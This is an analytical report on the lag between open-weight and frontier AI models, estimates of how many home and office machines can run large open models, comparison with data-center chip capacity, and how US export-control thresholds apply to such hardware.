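Owners of larger machines can choose among more models, so it matters to them how far open models in general lag behind the frontier. Several groups estimated this lag in 2026, each using a different method.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a model's weights became public and the first day a closed model on sale had reached the same score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day from January to late May and averages the results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each "era", such as the arrival of reliable coding agents. A forum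 analysis of 17 benchmarks takes a series of scores and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later studies of particular skills.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
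| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | First closed models of the agent era | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Forum analysis | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Finding and exploiting security flaws | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Forum analysis | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

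Part of the spread comes from when the lag is measured. The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. This is why Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro rose from 64 to 93 days in a month. An average over many days will therefore be longer than the lag at release.

The estimated lag also depends on how Epoch treats ties. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. The likely ranges of those scores overlap heavily, so the two models can count as tied. If Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

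The largest difference is between public and private tests. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. The forum analysis may overstate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Even so, the lag a user would notice on unfamiliar work is probably closer to seven months or more than to Raschka's two or three. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

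All these estimates compare released models. Companies often finish a model months before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4. Open models are therefore further behind the companies' best internal models than behind their released ones.

The estimates also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up has halved in each era, from roughly 17 months to 8.5 and then to between 4.8 and 6. This pattern is based on only three eras, and 6 months is more than half of 8.5. Their method measures how fast an advance spreads, which can speed up without bringing open models closer to the frontier. For example, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5.

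Epoch's average gap rose slightly, from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months in 2026. In the forum analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Raschka's lags at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, with no clear trend over the whole period. Open models have probably stayed a few months behind for two years.

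### Which gap is narrowing

The gap has narrowed most clearly between models that fit on a desktop and the largest open ones. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind models with 28 and 63 times as many parameters. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro as the two highest-scoring open models. Willison reports that an earlier version of V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters in 167 GB of files. If V4.1 Flash is about that size, it would fit on a $10,799 Mac Studio with 256 GB, while K3.1 Pro needs three of the largest Macs.

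Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmark scores, which may overstate a small model's ability more than a large model's. The two comparisons also can't be combined. K3 ranked third among all models in July but scores about 44 on the version of the index where K3.1 Pro scores 55, so Artificial Analysis appears to have made the test harder. Qwen's August score of 52 therefore can't be compared directly with K3.1 Pro's 55.

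A single desktop has also gained on the closed frontier only if V4.1 Flash's score can be trusted. When the 512 GB Mac went on sale in March 2025, the best model it could hold was R1, which matched a closed model from six months earlier. In December 2026, such a Mac can hold GLM-5.2, which matches a closed model from nine months earlier. If V4.1 Flash is as good as K3.1 Pro, the lag is only about three months.

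Those index results also don't measure waiting time. The V4.1 Flash score is for its "max" setting, at which a model typically reasons longest before answering. An M3 Ultra ran the earlier V4 Flash at 35 tokens a second, and at that speed 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 24 minutes. A data center could finish several times faster.

The size gap will widen again if Moonshot makes its next flagship larger, as it reportedly plans. Unless Apple raises its 512 GB limit, running that model at its released precision will take even more linked machines.

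## How many such machines exist

Outside data centers, roughly 5 to 22 million graphics cards and Macs can run a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a comfortable speed. Perhaps 400,000 to 2.7 million machines can run a 120-billion-parameter model. Probably fewer than 300,000 Mac Studios have the 256 or 512 GB of memory that larger models need. For machines that can hold a model with a trillion parameters or more, there is only a loose upper limit of a few million, nearly all of them ordinary servers.

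These ranges are wide because most of the numbers behind them are assumptions. Even on the high estimates, all the cards, Macs and small AI desktops together have about a quarter of the memory bandwidth of the AI chips in data centers, and data centers are growing much faster.

### What each amount of memory can run

| Usable memory | Typical machines | Models that fit at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
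| 24–32 GB | Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 or 5090 | Qwen3.8 27B (18 GB) |
| 96–128 GB | DGX Spark, Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | gpt-oss-120b (65 GB), Qwen3.5-122B (76 GB) |
| 256–512 GB | Mac Studio | MiMo-V2.5 (174 GB), K2-Horizon (211 GB); with 512 GB, DeepSeek-R1 (405 GB) and GLM-5.2 (418 GB) |
| 1 TB or more | Large server | Kimi K2.5 (563 GB), DeepSeek V4 Pro (about 900 GB); with 1.5 TB, Kimi K3 (1,560 GB) |

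"Usable" memory is memory that the processor running the model can read at 200 GB/s or more. Graphics cards, Apple's faster chips, small AI desktops and most servers have memory this fast, but an ordinary PC's main memory reaches only about 90 GB/s. A machine that falls between two size classes counts in the smaller one, so the 768 GB server that ran Kimi K2.5 is grouped with the 256–512 GB machines even though it can run a trillion-parameter model.

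### Graphics cards with 24 GB or more

The best public data on gaming PCs comes from Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online store for PC games. Each month it asks a sample of users to share details of their hardware. Valve (2025) and Valve (2026) give these shares of all the computers surveyed:

| Card | Memory | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 0.82% | 0.65% |
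| RX 7900 XTX | 24 GB | 0.52% | 0.42% |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 0.43% | 0.32% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 0.34% | 0.38% |
| These four cards | | 2.11% | 1.77% |
| All computers listed with 24 or 32 GB | | 2.79% | 6.91% |

In 2025 the share listed with 24 or 32 GB roughly matched the share of the four main cards (the last two rows). The remaining 0.7% could be laptops, professional cards and a few rarer gaming cards. By September 2026 the share listed with 24 or 32 GB had more than doubled while the share of the four main cards had fallen, so something other than card sales must have changed.

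The likely cause is a change in how Steam detects graphics memory. Many PCs have both a graphics card and a simpler graphics processor built into the main chip, and Steam sometimes reported the wrong one. According to TweakTown's *Valve updates Steam to fix incorrect GPU data*, Valve fixed this by having Steam report whichever has more memory. But a built-in graphics processor uses main memory, and Windows normally lets it use up to half, so a PC with 64 GB of main memory could appear to have 32 GB of graphics memory.

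Other figures support this explanation. In September a new 64 GB category appeared with 0.50% of computers, although no gaming card has that much memory. The 20 GB category had 1.39%, but the main gaming card of that size, the RX 7900 XT, had only 0.29%. When 16 GB became the most common amount, HotHardware also suspected a quirk in the survey, because older and cheaper cards dominate on Steam.

By November 2026 the 24 GB share had fallen back to 2.32% (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya*, 2026), close to the 2.20% of a year earlier. Judd (2026) wrote in *Steam Hardware Survey* that the month's swings in graphics memory looked like a sampling error or another change in detection.

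The sample also varies. In September the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 percentage points to 31.4%. The RTX 5070's share rose by 2.3 points to 5.86% in the same month, then fell to 3.68% by November. More than a third of those cards can't have gone out of use in two months. The shares of the four large cards moved much less, so they are a better basis for an estimate than the memory categories.

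Converting these shares into a number of machines requires the number of Steam users, which is also uncertain. DemandSage gives 132 million monthly users, which it says is the last figure Valve announced, in 2021. AleksandarK's *Steam Breaks its Own Record* repeats a report of more than 220 million. The higher number is plausible because the peak number of people online at once grew from 25 to 42 million in about five years, according to Valve's review of 2025, quoted by GamesMarket. If monthly users had grown in proportion, there would now be about 222 million.

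A 1.77% share would put the four cards in 2.3 million computers based on the lower user count, or 3.9 million based on the higher one. This assumes one computer per user, although some people own several and others share one. The survey also misses cards in computers that don't run Steam, such as an RTX 4090 moved from a gaming PC to an AI server.

### Checking against shipments

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counts the graphics cards that manufacturers ship. Its count includes cards in computers that never run Steam, but the firm doesn't break the count down by memory size in its public summaries.

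*Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) reports shipments of 12.0 million graphics cards in the third quarter of 2025, and I-Connect007 cites a figure of 11.5 million from Peddie's firm for the fourth. *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie) reports 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, and the 10% increase implies about 11.4 million for the first. The total for the four quarters is about 47 million cards.

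Valve's data gives an estimate of the missing share. The desktop cards that Valve listed by name in September 2026 were in about 66% of the computers surveyed. The four large cards were in 1.77% of the computers, so they made up about 2.7% of the listed desktop cards. The share may be lower among all cards sold, since office PCs rarely have a $2,000 card. It may be higher among recent sales, as Peddie reports that sales of high-end cards spiked in 2026 even as prices rose, perhaps because people expected prices to rise further.

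Peddie also forecasts how many cards will be in use. Its forecast for 2029 rose from 152 to 172 million within one quarter, even though the firm had become more pessimistic about shipments. Its latest forecast is 193 million for 2030. These forecasts are too unstable to be precise, but if 150 to 190 million cards are in use today, 2.7% of them would be 4 to 5 million large cards. That is slightly more than the Steam estimate, as expected, because Peddie's count includes cards outside gaming PCs.

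### A low and a high estimate

Each row of the table multiplies units sold by the share with enough memory and the share still in use. An asterisk marks an assumed number. The server rows cover only machines outside data centers.

| Machines | Estimate | Units sold | Enough memory | Still in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, 24–32 GB | low | 210 million* | 2%* | 60%* | 2.5 million |
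| | high | 284 million* | 4%* | 90%* | 10.2 million |
| Macs, 32–64 GB | low | 100 million* | 3%* | 80%* | 2.4 million |
| | high | 125 million* | 10%* | 95%* | 11.9 million |
| Macs, 96–192 GB | low | 100 million* | 0.3%* | 80%* | 0.24 million |
| | high | 125 million* | 1%* | 95%* | 1.2 million |
| Other machines, 96–128 GB | low | 0.3 million* | 50%* | 95%* | 0.14 million |
| | high | 2 million* | 75%* | 100%* | 1.5 million |
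| Mac Studios, 256–512 GB | high only | 1.4 million* | 20%* | 100%* | 0.28 million |
| Servers, 256–768 GB | high only | 15 million* | 50%* | 90%* | 6.8 million |
| Servers, 1 TB or more | high only | 15 million* | 20%* | 90%* | 2.7 million |

The graphics card rows cover six years because the RTX 3090 came out in 2020. The low estimate assumes that manufacturers shipped 35 million cards a year and implies that 126 million cards of all sizes are still in use. The high estimate assumes 47 million a year and implies 255 million still in use. Peddie's forecasts fall between these two totals. The most likely number of large cards is about 4 million, because the Steam and shipment methods both give results close to that.

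The Mac estimates are weaker, partly because Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018. The table assumes sales of 20 to 25 million Macs a year for five years. To run the 27-billion-parameter model, a Mac needs one of the faster chips and 32 GB of memory, because the operating system and other programs share that memory. Valve's survey can't show how many Macs qualify, because they made up only 1.92% of the computers in September 2026 and nearly all of them were listed under one name, "Apple M2".

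In the survey, 0.53% of all computers had more than 64 GB of main memory, which gives a rough idea of how rare such machines are. The table uses 0.3% to 1% for Macs. The Mac share could be higher than Valve's figure because programmers and video editors have reason to buy that much memory, while gamers have little. But most Macs are inexpensive laptops that aren't sold with 96 GB.

The "other machines" are the DGX Spark and similar boxes, computers with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, and PCs with a 96 GB workstation card. The 0.3 to 2 million units in the table aren't based on sales figures, and the real number could be outside that range. The share with enough memory is below 100% because many of the AMD machines have less than 96 GB.

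The table gives only an upper limit for the largest Mac Studios. Apple sold versions with 256 GB or more for about 17 months in total, first with the M3 Ultra and then with the M5 Ultra. If Mac Studios made up as many as 4% of all Macs sold in that time and a fifth of their buyers chose 256 GB or more, Apple would have sold 280,000 of these larger versions. The true number could easily be several times lower, given the price of $9,499 or more for a 512 GB machine.

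Ordinary servers make up most of the machines with larger memory. The table assumes that companies buy 15 million servers a year, keep them for about five years and put a fifth of them in offices, shops and factories instead of data centers. It also assumes that half of these have 256 to 768 GB of memory and another fifth have 1 TB or more. Each of these figures could be off by a factor of two, and the errors could compound. Even so, the result suggests that more of the machines that could hold very large models were bought for databases and business software than for AI. Only servers with at least 1.5 TB of memory could hold Kimi K3 as released.

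### Slower machines

Many more computers qualify if slower speeds are acceptable. Nearly half of the computers in Valve's September survey had at least 32 GB of main memory, or 64 to 107 million PCs. All of them could hold Qwen3.8 27B, but reading its 18 GB file for each token at 90 GB/s limits output to about 5 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models suit these PCs better. A PC with more than 64 GB of memory could run Qwen3.5-122B at up to 16 tokens a second, because it would need to read only about 5.6 GB per token. Steam users have perhaps 0.7 to 1.2 million such PCs.

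A laptop with 64 GB of memory ran Kimi K3 at about 0.6 tokens a second by streaming the model from a drive, which required about 1 TB of space. In September 2026, 4.2% of Steam computers had at least 64 GB of memory, and about a fifth had at least 1 TB of free drive space. If memory and free space were unrelated, 0.9% of Steam computers would have both, or roughly 1 to 2 million machines. People who buy a lot of memory probably also buy large drives, which would raise the number, but some of the free space is on hard disks, which are much too slow for streaming the model.

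So the answer for K3 ranges from a few machines to a few million, depending on how long the owner will wait.

### Comparison with data centers

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the largest designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold. It converts these counts into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of NVIDIA's H100. Google's TPUv7, which is 2.3 times as fast, counts as 2.3 H100s.

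In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. A later Epoch AI estimate puts the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1-fold a year. If these chips can read their full memory 33 times a second, the figure Xia and colleagues give for data-center GPUs, they hold about 2.1 million TB of memory in total.

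The next table sets these totals against all the graphics cards, Macs and small AI desktops in the estimate, leaving out ordinary servers.

| | Outside data centers, low | Outside data centers, high | Data-center AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.18 million TB | 1.2 million TB | about 2.1 million TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.5 million TB/s | 18 million TB/s | about 70 million TB/s |
| Computing speed | 0.7 million H100 equivalents | 3 million H100 equivalents | more than 15 million H100 equivalents |

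Graphics cards provide most of the speed outside data centers. The four large cards, weighted by their shares on Steam, average 26 GB of memory, 1.15 TB/s of bandwidth and about a quarter of an H100's computing speed, according to their makers' specifications. Macs have plenty of memory but are much slower. The table uses assumed averages of 32 to 40 GB of memory and 0.2 to 0.4 TB/s of bandwidth for the smaller Macs.

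At the high estimate, ordinary servers outside data centers would hold more than 4 million TB of memory, about twice as much as all the AI chips. Their bandwidth would average about 0.4 TB/s each, adding less than 4 million TB/s in total. They could hold many copies of a very large model, but would run them slowly.

Epoch AI says most of the estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The estimates count chips on delivery, which may be months before a data center switches them on, and include chips that have since gone out of use. They leave out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras. Epoch AI's bandwidth range of 68 to 75 million TB/s reflects only uncertainty about which versions of each chip customers bought.

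The data-center totals are also out of date, and correcting them would make the gap larger. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is two-thirds of the high estimate for all home and office machines in the table combined. If data-center bandwidth grew 4.1-fold in a year while the number of home machines stayed the same, the share outside data centers would fall from a quarter to about 6%, even on the high estimate.

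### Why the totals overstate what scattered machines can do

Together, the world's data-center AI chips have enough memory for about 1.3 million copies of Kimi K3. A million gaming cards would in theory have enough combined memory for about 16,000 copies, but no single card can hold a whole copy.

A group of owners would need 65 cards with 24 GB each to hold K3's weights. Together, the cards could read memory at about 65 TB/s, enough for more than 400 tokens a second by the bandwidth formula. But if K3's layers were split among 65 homes, the 20-millisecond delays assumed earlier would limit the group to less than one token a second.

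Reliability would be another problem. If each home computer were switched on and connected 99% of the time, all 65 would be available together only 52% of the time. Spare machines with copies of the same layers would help but would require more cards.

Many users could share such a chain, with the first computer processing one person's token while the second processed another's. This would raise total output without making anyone's answer faster. Data centers use fast connections between chips to avoid these delays. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares AI hardware by memory and the links between chips as well as computing speed.

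Even for a model that fits on one machine, home cards produce less output than data center hardware with the same bandwidth, because a home card usually serves one person for a few hours a day and gains nothing from batching.

The totals are more meaningful for work that divides into separate jobs. If a million people each use a 27-billion-parameter model to summarize different documents, their machines don't need to exchange data, so a million cards do a million times the work of one. Scattered machines can therefore do a lot of computing with small models, but they can't easily combine to run a larger one.

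### What downloads show

Download counts seem to offer a more direct measure of how many people run these models. A Hugging Face collection of models compressed for a single Mac Studio lists these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, about 3 bits | 1 trillion | 201,000 |
| GLM-5.1, about 4 bits | 744 billion | 1,810 |
| MiniMax M2.7, 3 bits | 229 billion | 497 |
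| MiniMax M2.7, 8 bits | 229 billion | 375 |

It is very unlikely that 201,000 people have run this copy of Kimi K2.6 on their own Macs. Another K2.6 copy ran on one M3 Ultra at about 3.3 bits per weight. At that precision, this copy would take up about 410 GB and need a machine with 512 GB of memory. At $9,499 each, 201,000 such machines would have cost $1.9 billion. That number of machines is nearly three-quarters of the high estimate for all Mac Studios with 256 GB or more, and every owner would have had to choose this copy from the many available.

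The comparison with GLM-5.1 supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.1 also needs a 512 GB Mac and is offered to the same people in the same collection, but Kimi has 111 times as many downloads. Kimi may well be more popular, though hardly by that much. The smallest MiniMax copy needs less than a quarter of the memory, so many more people own a machine that can run it, yet it has fewer than 500 downloads.

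The most likely explanation is automated traffic. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, such as the one that describes a model's settings, and can't tell whether a person then ran the model. A program that checks for a new version every time it starts, or a test that fetches the files onto a new rented machine every time it runs, can add thousands of downloads. One busy script could account for most of the 201,000. The collection also gives no period for its counts, so older models may have had more time to accumulate downloads.

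Download counts can also understate the number of machines. A company may download a model once and copy it to fifty computers, and some users, especially in China, get the same files from other websites. Someone who downloads a different compressed version of K2.6 isn't included in this figure. The counts therefore provide neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of machines. The figures of a few hundred to 2,000 for the other models look more like downloads by a small group of enthusiasts, but that is only an impression.

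A survey could answer the question better if it asked people which model they had run in the past month and on what machine. It would need a very large sample because few people own such machines. If one household in a thousand had a computer with 96 GB of usable memory, a random survey of 10,000 households would find about ten.

### Machines that can run a model and machines that do

Most owners of a 24 GB graphics card bought it to play games. If one in ten of the likely total of 4 million cards were also used to run language models, there would be 400,000 users. That share is a guess, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. The share is probably much higher for the DGX Spark, which has little use apart from AI, and close to zero for the ordinary servers in the estimate, which are busy with other work.

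The number of machines already running these models helps answer current questions, such as how much business cloud companies are losing or how many people keep their conversations private. The number of machines capable of running them matters more for what could happen after someone releases a new model. The owner of a capable machine can start running a model quickly, paying only for electricity. At 100 megabits a second, the 18 GB file for Qwen3.8 27B downloads in 24 minutes, while Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours.

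The same machine can also become more capable without any change in its hardware, because small models keep improving. Counts of machines by memory size are therefore a poor guide to what those machines will be able to do in a year.

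## Which of these machines export rules cover

Under the published limits, NVIDIA's GB300 deskside computer needs a US license to be sold to China. The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 are also over the limit, but their desktop versions qualify for an exception if the seller notifies the government first. A DGX Spark, a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra and a DDR5 server don't need a license, although all three can hold much larger models than either card. The limits depend on how fast a chip calculates, while running a large model for one person depends mostly on memory.

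### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists the goods that need a license for certain destinations. AI chips come under entry 3A090, which is printed in Federal Register (2025). The limits in that text still appear to be current. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes new destinations and a new rule for data centers but no new limits.

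The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest TPP counts. NVIDIA often advertises speeds that assume the chip can skip many zeros. The rule excludes that speedup, so the speed that counts is usually half the advertised one.

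The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. Without it, a company could stay under the TPP limit by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

| TPP | Performance density | Chips designed or marketed for data centers | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | license | license, with an exception |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more | license | no license |
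| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more | license | no license |
| under 1,600 | any | no license | no license |

Under the license exception Notified Advanced Computing, a seller notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before exporting to China, and BIS can still require a license. The exception grew out of the 2023 revision of the rules. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes that revision as adding a notification requirement for a few high-end gaming chips. Data-center chips can also use the exception if their total processing performance is under 4,800 and their performance density is under 5.92.

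### Applying the limits

The table uses the makers' published speeds without the zero-skipping shortcut, except for the last two rows, which are estimates.

| Machine | Calculation | TPP per chip | Memory | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 deskside machine | 15,000 × 4 bits | about 60,000 | 748 GB | license |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2,000 × 4 bits | 8,000 | 96 GB | license for the server version, notification for the desktop ones |
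| RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 bits | 6,704 | 32 GB | notification |
| DGX Spark | 500 × 4 bits | 2,000 | 128 GB | no license |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | about 127 × 16 bits | about 2,000 | up to 512 GB | no license |
| DDR5 server, EPYC 9175F | at most 3.1 × 64 bits | at most 200 | 768 GB | no license |

An exporter is unlikely to get a license to ship the GB300 machine to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The GB300's GPU exceeds both limits, with a bandwidth of about 7,100 GB/s. Chips that qualify still need independent testing in the United States, and shipments to China can't exceed half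 of those to US customers.

Whether export rules cover the RTX PRO 6000 depends on how NVIDIA markets each version. NVIDIA calls the Server Edition a data-center GPU and the two Workstation Editions desktop GPUs. BIS might not accept that distinction, since all three use the same chip design.

NVIDIA has made slower gaming cards for China instead of relying on notification. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. According to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*, the Chinese version has 456 of the original's 512 matrix units, which lowers its TPP to about 4,700. Its successor, the RTX 5090D, has a TPP of 4,750.

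The DGX Spark falls outside the rule only because NVIDIA doesn't market it for data centers. If NVIDIA did, the density limit would apply, and at a TPP of 2,000, any chip smaller than 625 square millimeters would need a license. The Spark's chip is almost certainly smaller than that, given the size of the box.

Apple doesn't publish a figure that converts directly to TPP. The M3 Ultra's graphics processor does about 28 trillion operations a second, and Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 4.5 times the peak computing speed for AI. At 16 bits, that gives the M5 Ultra a TPP of about 2,000. The chip's separate neural processor would add several hundred, leaving the total far below 4,800.

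The server estimate starts from AMD (2026), which rates its processors on an older export measure that multiplies 64-bit speed by 0.3 for processors of this kind. The EPYC 9175F's rating of 0.933 therefore implies 3.1 trillion operations a second and a TPP of about 200. AMD's fastest listed processor would have a TPP of about 1,150. Intel uses the same measure, but the measure does not count the AMX instructions, which work on low-precision numbers, so the largest Intel server chips would need a separate calculation.

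These results cover only the hardware limits. Military users and buyers on US sanctions lists may need a license for much less powerful equipment. A server containing an RTX 5090 faces the same requirement as the card. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports BIS guidance from May 2026 that companies headquartered in China need a license wherever they receive the chips.

### What a limit on computing speed misses

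Computing speed is a sensible measure for training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 10 trillion tokens, the training took about 6 trillion trillion operations. A DGX Spark running at full speed with 16-bit numbers would need roughly 1,600 years to do that many.

Sixteen of those machines can nevertheless run the finished model at about 21 tokens a second. Their chips have a combined TPP of 32,000, but the limit applies to each chip separately, so the buyer needs no license for any of them. For the same reason, a buyer who links four Mac Studios needs no license.

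Export rules restrict the RTX 5090 but not the DDR5 server, although the server is more useful to someone who asks short questions. Its EPYC 9175F processor ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at up to 12.9 tokens a second without a graphics card. The RTX 5090 has more than 30 times the processor's TPP but can hold only about 40 billion parameters by itself. The server reads long prompts very slowly because it has much less computing power.

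### Limits on memory bandwidth

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit, but gave it 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to export the H20 and other chips with similar bandwidth to China. The memory bandwidth limit is 1.4 TB/s, according to news reports about a notice Intel sent to Chinese customers.

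BIS doesn't appear to have published that number, which reached companies through individual notices. NVIDIA's products offer indirect support for it. After the H20 restriction, the company reportedly told its partners to stop selling the RTX 5090D, according to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Reportedly Prepares For a Ban On The GeForce RTX 5090D*. That card met the TPP limit but had a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. Two months later, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps GeForce RTX 5090 DD For China As Export-Compliant Model* (2025) reported a replacement with the same number of cores and less memory. It has 384 data wires, each carrying 28 billion bits a second:

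384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB/s

A card that lands just below 1,400 suggests that the reported limit was real and that NVIDIA thought it applied to gaming cards. It is unclear whether the limit still applies. NVIDIA later said the government had assured it that H20 licenses would be granted (TweakTown's *US government greenlights NVIDIA selling GPUs to Chinese customers*), but this means the H20 still needed a license. The 6,500 GB/s figure in the January 2026 policy doesn't settle the question either, because it affects how BIS reviews applications, not whether exporters have to apply.

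The M5 Ultra has 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A successor with 17% more would reach the reported limit, and Apple's last increase was 50%. But there seem to be no reports that Apple received such a notice. The limit also doesn't depend on memory capacity, so under it a 24 GB card with 1.5 TB/s would need a license but a 512 GB Mac wouldn't.

Entry 3A090 also covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips used in data-center GPUs, if it supplies more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter. Each memory chip on an RTX 5090 supplies 112 GB/s from a package of about 168 square millimeters, or about 0.67 GB/s per square millimeter. The memory in small desktops is even slower. The limit excludes memory already packaged with a processor.

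### Rented chips in overseas data centers

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with another way around the controls, renting chips that never enter China. Suppliers now need a license for covered chips if they know a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data center or across several linked ones. Data centers that were already providing that much have 90 days to get a license.

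The threshold of twelve million equals about 200 of the GPUs in the GB300 machine. SGLang's setup for Kimi K3 uses eight such GPUs, so Chinese customers could rent enough for 25 copies of the model at one data center without reaching the threshold. The rule targets companies that train models or serve very large numbers of users. It doesn't cover a person using a machine at home, and DGX Sparks and Macs wouldn't count toward the total even in a data center, because entry 3A090 doesn't cover their chips.

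Part of the rule affects ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a license requirement for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with US headquarters. A local firm in Singapore would need a license for a GB300 deskside machine. The rule's stated purpose is to keep Chinese companies from using rented chips to train or run advanced models. Running an open model for a few people, unlike training, doesn't need the large capacity that the rule restricts.

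### Whether controls should reach further

There is little direct debate about local hardware, and most of the relevant arguments come from work on governing computing power in general. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend excluding small-scale computing from rules on computing power. They argue that training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialized chips, which governments can track, and that overseeing ordinary computers as well would threaten privacy and burden people who pose little risk.

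The machines' limited performance supports that position. Most generate about 20 tokens a second with the largest model they can run. Even on the high estimate, all the graphics cards, Macs and small AI desktops in homes and offices worldwide together have only about a quarter of the total memory bandwidth of the world's data-center AI chips. The rules are also proving hard to enforce on much more powerful hardware. After the November rule, sellers reportedly put thousands of B300 GPUs up for resale, and a vendor in Shenzhen spoke of selling to Russians and Iranians as well (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Earlier that month, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. One B300 has about 26 times the memory bandwidth of a DGX Spark, so inspectors'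 time is probably better spent on B300s.

The case for going further rests on a trend toward wider access to AI abilities. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that as an AI ability requires less computing, more people gain access to it, although the largest companies still reach new abilities first. The recent progress of small models fits this pattern. Sastry and colleagues also wrote before anyone could download a model of Kimi K3's size. No authority can inspect millions of private computers, and nobody can take back the weights once the computers' owners have them.

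Even strict proposals don't cover most such machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. By that measure, the 16 Sparks that ran K3 equal two H100s, and a tower with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards equals four.

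A limit low enough to cover these machines would also restrict ordinary computers. The RTX 5070, among the most common gaming cards on Steam, has a TPP of about 1,976, almost the same as a DGX Spark. Lowering the limit to 1,900 for all chips would also cover millions of gaming PCs.

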